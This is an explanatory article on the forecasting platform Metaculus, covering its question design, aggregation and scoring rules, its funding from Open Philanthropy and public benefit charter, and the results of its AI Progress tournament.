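# Metaculus's AI forecasts: the grants behind them, their accuracy and their use

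## How Metaculus produces and scores a forecast

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. AI is one of its main subjects, and users have forecast benchmark results, export bans, the funding of AI companies and the date when a general AI system will arrive. Its "About" page lists just over three million predictions and 21,138 questions, of which 9,201 have resolved. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy has paid for much of its AI work.

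Two scientists started the site in 2015. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the benefits and dangers of technologies such as AI. Greg Laughlin is an astrophysicist whose interests in prediction run from high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. In its FAQ Metaculus describes the purpose as a central place for making and combining predictions, so that people, companies and governments can decide better. (The name comes from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.)

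Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a forecast. They stake nothing, so Metaculus is not a prediction market, though people often take it for one. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. A share that pays one dollar and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Because Metaculus users state probabilities instead of staking money, *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts, classes the method as a forecasting tournament. Some tournaments pay cash to the most accurate forecasters, but the money comes from a prize pool and not from the losers. Each user has one standing forecast per question, so a confident user can't push the combined forecast further by betting more.

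### From draft to resolution

Metaculus staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. For example, a user could propose a question on whether an AI system will score at least 90% on a new mathematics benchmark before January 1, 2028. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them, often heavily.

Most of the work in writing a question goes into the resolution criteria, which set out in advance how the answer will be decided. For a question about an AI benchmark, the criteria must specify whether a company's own report of its score counts or only the benchmark's public leaderboard, whether the model must be on sale, and whether it may try each problem a hundred times. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and a careful reader should be able to apply them both before and after the event. The background section above them does not affect how the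 question is resolved. Some phrases have standard meanings. For example, "before January 1, 2028" means before midnight UTC at the start of that day.

When a question opens, forecasters use a slider to set a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, and they can change it as often as they like until the question closes. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period so that early answers don't anchor later ones. Administrators avoid changing the criteria once a question has opened, since that would alter the meaning of forecasts already made, but they sometimes issue clarifications.

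Old forecasts are a problem on questions that run for a year or more, because people lose interest and don't update them. Metaculus (2025) reported that forecasters could now withdraw forecasts they no longer wanted to maintain, a change it made around the time it completely rewrote the site in 2024. By default, the site now also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, or about five weeks on a question open for a year, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it.

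Forecasters can submit predictions until a question's closing date. The resolution date is an estimate of when the answer will be clear, and the two dates can be days or years apart. For example, one question about Metaculus's leaderboard opened on October 30, 2024, closed on December 31 and resolved on January 9, 2025.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. If the leaderboard shows 91% in September 2027, the benchmark question resolves Yes, and the administrators can move its closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain. If reports conflict and nobody can establish what the model scored, the question resolves as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question no longer works, for example because the benchmark's owners replaced half the problems, the administrators may annul it. (Before April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both cases.) If the leaderboard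 disappears, they first look for an equivalent source. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so any accuracy record excludes them.

Metaculus also annuls questions for which one of the answers could not be established in practice. "Will any company secretly train a model above a certain size before 2028?" could resolve Yes after a leak, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish a No. Skilled forecasters would notice this and raise their forecasts. Metaculus's policy is to annul such a question even if the leak occurs. For questions that it thinks could be among the 1% with the most impact, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

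The benchmark question is binary, meaning the answer is yes or no, and a forecast is one probability. A continuous question on the same subject would ask for a number ("What will be the highest score on January 1, 2028?") or a date ("When will a system first reach 90%?"). The forecaster draws a whole probability distribution by adjusting the position and shape of a curve or by combining up to five curves. The ends of the range may be closed, as with a percentage that can't exceed 100, or open. With an open end, the forecaster can put, for example, 15% on "later than the last date shown". This matters for AI questions about dates, where some people think the event is many decades off. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of options, and the probabilities on them add up to 100%.

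### Combining the forecasts

The number that most people quote from Metaculus is the Community Prediction. On a binary question it is a median of the users' current forecasts, weighted towards the recent ones. The site takes the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Forecast number n then gets the weight

w(n) = e^√n

If four people forecast 70%, 60%, 30% and 20%, in that order, their weights are about 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4, which add up to 19.9. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, pass half the total, or 9.9. The 20% forecast contributes 7.4 and the 30% forecast brings the sum to about 13, so the Community Prediction is 30%. The unweighted median would be 45%.

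With more forecasters, the weight falls more gradually from newer forecasts to older ones. Even with 100 forecasters, though, the ten newest forecasts hold about 43% of the total weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that roughly √N of a question's N forecasters need to update to shift the Community Prediction substantially. The Community Prediction is a median, so one person who answers 99.9% as a joke barely moves it. By default it excludes bots, the AI systems that submit forecasts without human help.

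The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. A six-month-old forecast keeps its full weight as the newest if nobody has made another since. On a busy question, a new forecast can lose most of its influence in a day. For continuous questions, Metaculus uses the same weights to combine the individual distributions into one.

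For years Metaculus also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which differed from the first in two main ways. It gave more weight to users with good records, measured by a reputation score that changed each time a question resolved, depending on how the user had done relative to others. It also extremized, pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. The usual argument for this is that forecasters hold different evidence. If ten people each arrive at 70% for different reasons, those reasons taken together may justify more than 70%, but the average is still 70%. One standard method of extremizing raises the odds to a power. A power of 1.5 turns a forecast of 70% into 78%. If the forecasters all read the same news, or are already overconfident, extremizing makes the result worse.

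Outsiders could not check how far the push went, because the algorithm was proprietary. *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024), which used Metaculus forecasts of influenza hospitalizations, gives the general form for continuous questions:

p(x) = π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + … + π_N p_N(x)

Here p_j(x) is the probability density that person j gives to the value x, and π_j is a weight that depends on that person's past performance. The site usually hid the Metaculus Prediction until a question closed, so users following an open question saw the Community Prediction.

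Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, according to its FAQ, which gives no reason. The timing suggests a link with the rewrite of the site, which also made the code public. However, *Updates to Metaculus API*, a notice to programmers posted shortly before the new site launched, still listed the Metaculus Prediction in the new data format. Old values remain available in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

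### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier = (p − o)²

where p is the probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for knowing nothing. It is possible to do worse: someone who picks probabilities at random will average about 0.33.

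The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(p of the actual outcome)

Higher scores are better, and the best possible score on binary questions is 0. The 80% forecast gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. The two rules mostly give similar results for moderate forecasts but differ on extreme ones.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log score, event happens | Log score, event doesn't |
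|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of 99.9% hardly more than a wrong forecast of 99%, but the log score penalizes it 50% more. A wrong forecast of 100% would receive an infinite penalty under the log score, which is one reason to stop the slider at 99.9%. A handful of confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average log score while leaving the average Brier score fairly good.

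The Brier score and the log score are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability given to the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72. Someone who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

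What users see on the site is usually a rescaled log score. The Baseline score sets 50% at zero and a perfect binary forecast at +100, so an 80% forecast earns +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. A user who truly believes 80% expects +28 on average from saying so, against +21 from saying 90% and −34 from saying 99%. (Peer scores, which compare users with each other, also start from the log score.)

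These formulas apply to a single moment, but a question may be open for years, so Metaculus averages a user's score over the question's lifetime. If a five-day question resolves Yes and a user makes no forecast on day 1, then forecasts 40% on day 2, 70% on days 3 and 4, and 80% on day 5, the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The main exception is the spot score, which uses only the forecast standing at one set time, normally when the Community Prediction becomes visible.

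Many AI questions, such as "Will X happen before 2030?", can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before resolution, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore counts every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero. Someone who holds 80% from the start of a one-year question that resolves Yes after ten weeks scores about +13 instead of +68.

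### Scoring a number or a date

On continuous questions the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result. The alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which uses the whole curve. With the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be x or less. H(x) is 0 if x is below the actual result and 1 otherwise. Each value of x corresponds to a yes-or-no question, "Will the result be x or less?", and the CRPS averages the Brier scores for all these questions. Lower scores are better.

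In the benchmark example, results can range from 0 to 100. Ana spreads her probability evenly between 60 and 80, and Ben spreads his evenly over the whole range. If the result is 70, Ana's CRPS is 0.017 and Ben's is 0.123. If the result is 30, Ben again gets 0.123, but Ana gets 0.367. Ana's narrower forecast gets the better (lower) score only if it is roughly right.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat near misses. If the result is 55, just outside Ana's range, her CRPS is 0.117, far better than the 0.367 she would get at 30. Her log score is about −4.6 in both cases, and would be minus infinity if Metaculus didn't add a thin layer of probability to every curve. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred used CRPS in an analysis for Metaculus in May 2023. One of them wrote in reply to a reader that rules like the log score have the more appealing theory but probably add noise in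 practice.

A forecast that reflects no knowledge gets a Brier score of 0.25, but its CRPS depends on where the result lands, even though the CRPS is built from Brier scores. A flat forecast like Ben's gets a CRPS from 0.083, when the result lands in the middle of the range, to 0.333, when it lands at an end. It would average 0.167 if results fell evenly across the range, so 0.15 is mediocre as a CRPS but decent as a Brier score. Doubling the width of the question's range would also halve Ana's CRPS without any change in her forecast. It is therefore safer to compare a CRPS with that of a flat forecast on the same questions than with a Brier score on different ones.

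### Calibration and hard questions

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% chance should happen. A single question can't show whether she is calibrated, and even over a few dozen questions, luck can affect the result a lot.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who gives every question a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 90% to fifty questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.09, because she could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

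The same arithmetic means that even an ideal forecaster will get a bad score on a set of close calls. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says exactly p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). That comes to 0.05 at 95%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%, and it is 0.21 or worse anywhere between 30% and 70%. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred made this point about AI questions, which they suspected were harder than most. Almost anyone will score well on a set of questions whose answers are nearly certain.

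They called p the "true probability". A reader objected that even a coin toss is predictable in principle to someone who knows enough about the throw. The same goes for a benchmark result, which a lab's own staff may know weeks before the public does. Good calibration with a Brier score near 0.25 could therefore mean either that nobody could have done better or that the forecasters knew little and were honest about it. Telling these apart requires someone else's forecasts on the same questions, made at the same time.

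## Who paid for the work, and the change to a public benefit corporation

Metaculus's forecasts are free to read and make. The company must pay people to edit and resolve questions and maintain the software, but unlike a prediction market, it has no trading fees to fund this work. Most of its publicly known income has come from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

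In November 2025 the public grants list of Open Philanthropy included five awards to Metaculus, worth $11,882,400 in all.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Work on forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and Metaculus's services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |
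| May 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with humans |

The 2019 award was a contract, a kind of support that Open Philanthropy doesn't usually publish. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser to the funder, recommended it. The contract led to a tournament on AI progress. The sum was ordinary for such work. In March 2021, for example, the funder gave Hypermind, another forecasting company, $121,124 for an AI forecasting tournament, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*.

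The May 2022 grant was 55 times as large and supported the platform in general. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to give "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others" better planning tools in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. In 2023 Open Philanthropy said it hoped for more accurate and better calibrated forecasts in fields relevant to its own work, including AI, so that organizations in those fields could make better decisions. A year later it repeated this almost word for word and added that Metaculus had a strong track record and offered forecasting services directly to organizations.

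These three platform grants make up 95% of the total. Only the first and last awards, $632,400 together, were specifically for AI forecasting. Open Philanthropy therefore supported the AI forecasts mostly indirectly, by funding a site that also hosts questions on elections and influenza. It named AI as one of its main reasons for funding the site. It made the last award after a request for proposals on testing AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. That money came from its program on risks from advanced AI, and the source mattered when the forecasting program later closed.

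Much of the platform money seems to have gone to staff and software. Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, called the 2022 grant "core funding" in *Metaculus Year in Review 2022* and wrote that the company had doubled its headcount that year. Metaculus also launched 13 tournaments, but their prizes totaled only $77,500. Dempsey said Metaculus had rewritten nearly all of its application in 2022, yet Chevalier, a Metaculus employee, attributed the 2024 rewrite partly to the age of the code. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the first rewrite left a lot of old code in place.

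The November 2025 list of grants has no award after May 2024. In the spring of 2026, a former top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold wrote in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that Metaculus "continues to receive millions of dollars per year". This was a fair description of 2022 to 2024, when three platform grants arrived about a year apart and averaged $3.75 million, but the published awards don't support it for the following year and a half. The 2024 grant may have been spread over several years, or the money may have come from another funder.

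The funder gave more forecasting money to the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, than to Metaculus. The institute received at least $16.4 million between December 2022 and February 2025, according to the grants Good Ventures lists.

### Other donors and paying clients

In 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism movement, gave Metaculus $300,000. The Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for a project that Metaculus launched in October 2022, in which users predicted figures from the statistics site Our World in Data 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The fund also supported a joint exercise with Good Judgment Inc, another forecasting company. Metaculus (2022) announced on October 28 that selected forecasters from each company would answer the same ten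 questions separately.

FTX filed for bankruptcy two weeks later. A reader who was thinking of advertising the Our World in Data prizes asked whether Metaculus still had the money to pay them. In a year-end letter, Dempsey called the project a standout and didn't mention the donor.

Metaculus also does work for clients. It offers to design tournaments around an organization's problem, and its main example is a yearly contest for Bridgewater, a hedge fund that uses the contest to find recruits. The 2025 contest had 46 questions, 3,348 participants and $25,000 in prizes. More than 17,000 people had registered, so most of them apparently never made a forecast. Organizations can also hire Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to forecast. For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Metaculus sent monthly reports with the Pros' forecasts and reasoning.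 Its other services include private copies of the platform and custom evaluations of AI models.

None of these service descriptions includes a price, and even well-known partners may not be paying Metaculus. Metaculus and some outside donors put up the $5,500 in prizes for a project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy has long supported. Metaculus also invites nonprofits to apply for grants jointly with it. Philanthropic money may therefore fund some of its work with partners too.

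As a private company, Metaculus doesn't have to publish accounts, so the share of its income that comes from clients is unknown. It had about 25 employees in 2023. If the three platform grants covered three years, they provided about $150,000 per employee per year, which could have paid for most of the staff. Clients might have brought in a comparable sum, but there is no public evidence that they did.

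### The new charter

By 2022 the founders had handed day-to-day management to Dempsey. She had been an adviser for over a year and had led a project on the pandemic before Metaculus made her chief executive. The founders stayed involved, one as president of the board. In September 2022 Dempsey announced that Metaculus had become a public benefit corporation.

Like any other for-profit company, a public benefit corporation has shareholders, can pay them dividends and pays tax on its profits, and its owners can sell it. It differs mainly in its directors' duties. The details vary between US states, and Dempsey didn't name the state whose law applies to Metaculus when announcing the change. Under Delaware's statute, the best known, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefits in its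 charter. This protects them legally if they give up some profit for a public purpose.

Outsiders have little power to enforce that purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. The state also requires the company to report on its public benefits only every two years, and only to its shareholders.

A US charity works under tighter rules than a public benefit corporation. It has no shareholders and can't distribute profits to the people who run it. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to charitable or public uses. In return, it pays no tax on most of its income, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. It generally has to file a yearly public return that covers its income, spending and top salaries. If Metaculus were a charity, it would be fairly easy to find out how much it depends on Open Philanthropy.

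The Metaculus charter contains three commitments:

- to foster the growth and learning of the communities that make forecasts and study forecasting;
- to help people who serve the public good by informing their decisions;
- to give the public more access to forecasts of public interest.

These aims are so broad that a working forecasting site would probably meet them every year. They don't mention accuracy, AI or independence from donors. In the announcement, Metaculus also made a more demanding promise to report on the commitments annually, which is more often than Delaware requires.

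### Did the grant lead to the charter?

Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* dates the $5.5 million award to May 2022. Dempsey announced it on July 28 under the title *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*, and Metaculus became a public benefit corporation about six weeks later. In her year-end letter, she placed the new charter "shortly after" the grant.

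A donor might have wanted the change because a $5.5 million grant to an ordinary company makes its shares more valuable, and a charter with public purposes gives some assurance that the owners won't just keep the gain for themselves. Dempsey gave a loosely similar reason, writing that the new structure suited the company's work with "nonprofits, foundations, public agencies, and academic research partners", among others. Open Philanthropy could have been one of the foundations she had in mind.

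But she didn't name the grant as a reason, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention the charter when it described this grant or the two later platform grants. The law didn't require the change either. US foundations can give money to ordinary companies for charitable purposes if they monitor the spending, and Open Philanthropy awarded this grant before Metaculus became a public benefit corporation. Dempsey also said the charter reflected a new mission statement from the spring. Metaculus could have applied for the grant and changed its charter for the same reason, that it wanted to serve the public more explicitly. The timing makes some connection plausible, but nothing in the public record shows that the funder asked for the change.

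### The yearly reports and the AI team

Dempsey's review of 2022 is the closest thing to a first annual report. It mentions all three public benefits and includes material on each. For example, Metaculus recruited over 30 Pro Forecasters, worked with the Virginia Department of Health on predicting a COVID-19 wave, and supplied forecasts for more than 800 articles on a news site. But she arranged the letter by company activity and didn't assess each commitment separately. Most of her figures are counts of what Metaculus did, and they don't show whether anyone decided differently as a result.

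Metaculus published another long review in February 2025, covering the period since mid-2024. It describes plenty of work that fits the charter, such as the CDC project and new tournaments in Spanish and Portuguese, but doesn't mention the charter. Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a similar review of 2023 or of the period after February 2025. It may have sent reports only to shareholders. If so, it may have met its legal duty, but the public can't check whether it has kept its promise.

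Other public benefit corporations have reported on their commitments more directly. Orudiakumo's *2025 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes through the charter commitments of System, a company that maintains a database of statistical relationships. It shows that System had not yet met the first, a free and open knowledge base. The company had so far given access only to specific universities and research organizations, and it planned to open various tools more widely in 2026.

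The September 2022 announcement also introduced an AI forecasting team. Dempsey promoted Lawrence Phillips, a machine learning engineer at the company, to lead it. When recruiting for the role, Metaculus had described the lead's job as developing "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda". Dempsey advertised for two analysts and another engineer, and said that Phillips would soon publish a detailed roadmap. By the end of the year, she listed AI forecasting as one of four new teams the company had built.

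Metaculus continued to work on AI, but its own accounts don't make clear whether the 2022 team did this work or whether the company dissolved the team and gave the subject to other staff. By February 2025 Metaculus was running tournaments for AI forecasters and an experimental index of readiness for general AI. It had also helped to organize a workshop at which 30 experts discussed AI's economic effects by 2030. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) draws together 11 Metaculus analyses of AI forecasters from October 2024 to May 2026. In 2022 Dempsey talked mainly about predicting the course of AI, but much of the later effort, including the work that the $532,400 grant paid for, went into measuring how well AI systems predict other things.

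Deger Turan became chief executive of Metaculus in 2024, after serving as president of the AI Objectives Institute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vehbi Deger Turan*. That June, Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would make its code open source, on the grounds that it builds tools "for the public benefit" and needs forecasters' trust. Metaculus still listed the three charter commitments in November 2025.

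### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grantmaking program, later called the Forecasting Fund, in February 2024 (Coefficient Giving, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, 2024). On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was winding the fund down, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It had planned to give $8–10 million to projects in that round and now expected to support fewer of them. The fund closed on March 30. Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on advanced AI.

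Neither notice explained the decision or what would happen to Metaculus, and Metaculus doesn't appear to have commented publicly. The decision may have had little practical effect at first. The last platform grant on the funder's list was already almost two years old, so Metaculus had presumably found other money or made its existing funds last. It also kept running contests. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026 offered $5,000 in prizes, and on December 1 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the company's latest contest between AI systems and human forecasters.

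The closure also left Metaculus other ways to get a grant. Open Philanthropy had given it $8.6 million before the forecasting program existed, and the money for the contests between humans and language models came from the AI program. Work of that kind could still qualify under Navigating Transformative AI. A general grant for the platform looks harder to get, because staff who choose between AI projects have less reason to pay for a website that also covers elections and influenza, even if the AI questions depend on the same software and users.

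The request for proposals was discouraging for Metaculus in two other ways. Coefficient Giving preferred nonprofits and said it would hold for-profit applicants to a higher bar. It made no exception for public benefit corporations, so Metaculus's new charter would not have helped. Coefficient Giving also expected AI systems to match or beat the best human forecasters soon, at much lower cost. If that is right, a funder that mainly wants accurate forecasts has less reason to support a large human crowd. It could still want a crowd to compare AI forecasts with, and the request cited Metaculus's AI benchmark as a standard that proposals for new accuracy tests would have to improve on.

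### A funder that also uses forecasts

Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted better forecasts for its own planning. Under the 2024 program, one team handled both the funder's internal forecasting and its grants to outside forecasters. Coefficient Giving says that its grantmakers often forecast the results of their own grants, a separate practice that doesn't require Metaculus. Still, an organization that pays for AI forecasts, and spends large sums because it assumes AI is risky, has a stake in what the forecasters predict.

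It would be difficult for a donor to influence the forecasts directly. Thousands of users, most of them unpaid, set the Community Prediction, and anyone who skews a forecast on next year's benchmark results to please a donor will lose points when the question resolves. This protection is much weaker for questions that won't resolve for decades, because nobody will lose points soon. The donor's interests can also affect which questions Metaculus asks, without anyone misstating a probability. In 2022 Metaculus named AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change as its main areas, and two of those four are the fields that Open Philanthropy singled out in its platform grants. The overlap may simply reflect a shared view of what is important, and in any case Open Philanthropy had openly said it was paying for better forecasts in those fields.

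The funder and the forecasters may also have shared the same views from the start. One of the Pro Forecasters Metaculus features used to be a research fellow at Coefficient Giving, on the team that compares causes within its global catastrophic risks work. This isn't evidence of bias, and knowing the subject probably makes her a better forecaster. But if grantmakers and forecasters read the same authors and move between the same organizations, a Metaculus forecast that agrees with the funder's own estimate supports that estimate less than an independent forecast would.

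Dependence on one donor also makes it harder to plan. Nuño Sempere's *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (Forecasting newsletter, 2025) described how forecasting projects could wait months for a decision from grantmakers who had little time and hadn't published a strategy. Such uncertainty is awkward for Metaculus, whose questions can stay open for decades. Someone will have to resolve the 100-year questions in its Our World in Data project in about 2122, and the project's donor collapsed within a month of the launch.

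Making the code open source reduces this risk somewhat. Metaculus reported that by February 2025 a dozen organizations had made their own copies of it, and a third of code contributors were from outside the company. If Metaculus ran out of money, another group could run similar software, but it would still have to attract forecasters and pay people to read the resolution criteria and decide what happened.

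## The AI progress tournament and the essay contest

Open Philanthropy's 2019 contract led to a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress, which Metaculus opened in December 2020. Forecasters predicted what certain numbers would be on fixed dates. The questions covered AI benchmark records, computing power, counts of research papers and economic indicators. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023) counts 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years.

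A typical benchmark question, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, concerned the record accuracy, as of January 14, 2022, of AI systems at labeling a collection of photographs called ImageNet. The Community Prediction was 87%, and the record was 88.3%. On a Metaculus question from 2021, 31 forecasters expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.85 trillion on the stock market on February 14, 2023. It was worth $1.05 trillion. On another question, the median forecast was that about 9,600 preprints on natural language processing would appear between January 2021 and January 2022, and the actual count was 8,066.

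The launch notice, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, called the tournament a proof of concept. Metaculus wanted a large set of AI forecasts over many time horizons to develop better ways of combining forecasts and to build "a map of the future of AI". Some participants complained during the opening round that the questions weren't very informative. They had a point, since one percentage point on ImageNet is little guide to how AI will affect the economy. But Metaculus couldn't use a question about the economy in 2040 to judge forecasters' accuracy within two years.

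### Rounds, rules and prizes

The tournament had three rounds, which Metaculus' *Hill Climbing Round* (2021) lists with their dates and numbers of questions.

| Round | Opened | Main horizon | Questions | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | December 9, 2020 | 6 months | 29 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | January 13, 2021 | 12 months | 29 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | February 13, 2021 | 24 months | 30 | $7,500 |

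These add up to 88 questions, not 111. Some questions asked about several dates, and Prieto probably counted each date separately.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) puts the total prize pool at $50,000. Besides the prizes for each round, Metaculus offered $20,000 to the five best forecasters over all three rounds (including $7,500 for the winner) and $6,500 for an essay contest. Three of the six advisory board members worked at OpenAI.

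Forecasters had about two months to submit predictions in each round. Metaculus used its usual time-averaged scores, which reward early forecasts, and gave points for accuracy and for beating the crowd. To win a prize in a round, a forecaster had to answer every question in it.

That requirement included "out-of-sample" questions, which would resolve only after the prizes had been paid and so couldn't affect anyone's ranking. Metaculus thought these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI. It also wanted the same people to answer both the shorter-range and the long-range questions so that it could compare accuracy across horizons. The rule's weakness was that a forecaster who cared only about the money had to enter something on the long-range questions but gained nothing by thinking about them.

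The tournament depended on a small group of regulars. The leaderboard for the Hill Climbing round lists 94 people. Forty have a score on only one question, while about 30 have scores on nearly all the questions that counted.

Hypermind, the other company that Open Philanthropy paid, held a parallel contest on its own prediction market. According to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* (2021), it had 26 questions on the same four themes, ran from February 16 to April 9, 2021, and offered about $7,000 in prizes. Hypermind's co-founder, Émile Servan-Schreiber, said in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence* that people who say AI will never do something always turn out to be wrong, and that enthusiasts are usually far too optimistic about the dates. He wanted to use the contest to find out whether a crowd could do better for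 2023 and 2030.

Metaculus barred its contestants from also playing on Hypermind. Because the two groups did not overlap, their forecasts would have allowed a good comparison between a market and a forecasting platform on the same questions. But Prieto left Hypermind's forecasts out of his analysis, and nobody else appears to have published the comparison.

### Did the forecasters expect too much progress or too little?

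Prieto, who worked for Open Philanthropy, analyzed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each question, he used the Metaculus Prediction, the aggregate that weighted users by past accuracy, as it stood when the question closed. He presented the conclusions as his own, not the funder's, and warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

To test for bias, he evaluated each forecast's cumulative distribution, the same F(x) used in the CRPS, at the actual result. For ImageNet accuracy in January 2022, for example, the middle half of the forecast ran from 86.5% to 87.6%. The actual figure, 88.3%, was at the 92nd percentile, meaning that the forecast probability of a result that low or lower was 92%.

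A lower number means more progress on some benchmarks, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Prieto reversed the scale on these questions so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than the forecasters expected.

If the forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of them between 0 and 10, a tenth between 10 and 20, and so on. Too many high percentiles would mean that forecasters underestimated progress, and too many low ones that they overestimated it. He checked for an even spread with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of results below each percentile and the share expected under an even spread. Across all 69 questions, the gap was too small to reject an even spread at the usual 5% level.

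The pooled result is weak reassurance, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and they did. When Prieto separated the categories, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They had also overestimated the economic indicators slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The averages for each category show the pattern:

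| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the result | Questions where a uniform guess did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 13 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 3 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 3 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 2 |

An unbiased set of forecasts would average around 50. Prieto tested the differences by comparing confidence intervals and running a regression with benchmarks as the baseline. The benchmark interval didn't overlap with those for computing power or papers, and overlapped only slightly with the one for economics.

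These tests treat the questions as independent, but the questions were far from independent. The 17 questions on paper counts covered only six research fields over overlapping periods. Forecasters expected exponential growth to continue, so when it slowed in 2021, a whole group of forecasts missed at once. The tournament's two worst misses were about the performance of graphics chips per dollar. The median forecast for January 2022 was 69 points per dollar, and the result was 23. Prieto attributed this to a temporary jump in chip prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, so it can hardly be counted as a mistake about AI.

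The benchmark result depends heavily on when the questions were due. On the 21 benchmark questions due in June 2021 or January 2022, the results fell on average at the 71st percentile. On the 11 due in February 2023, the resolved questions with the longest horizon, the average was the 47th percentile, so those forecasts did not underestimate the results on average.

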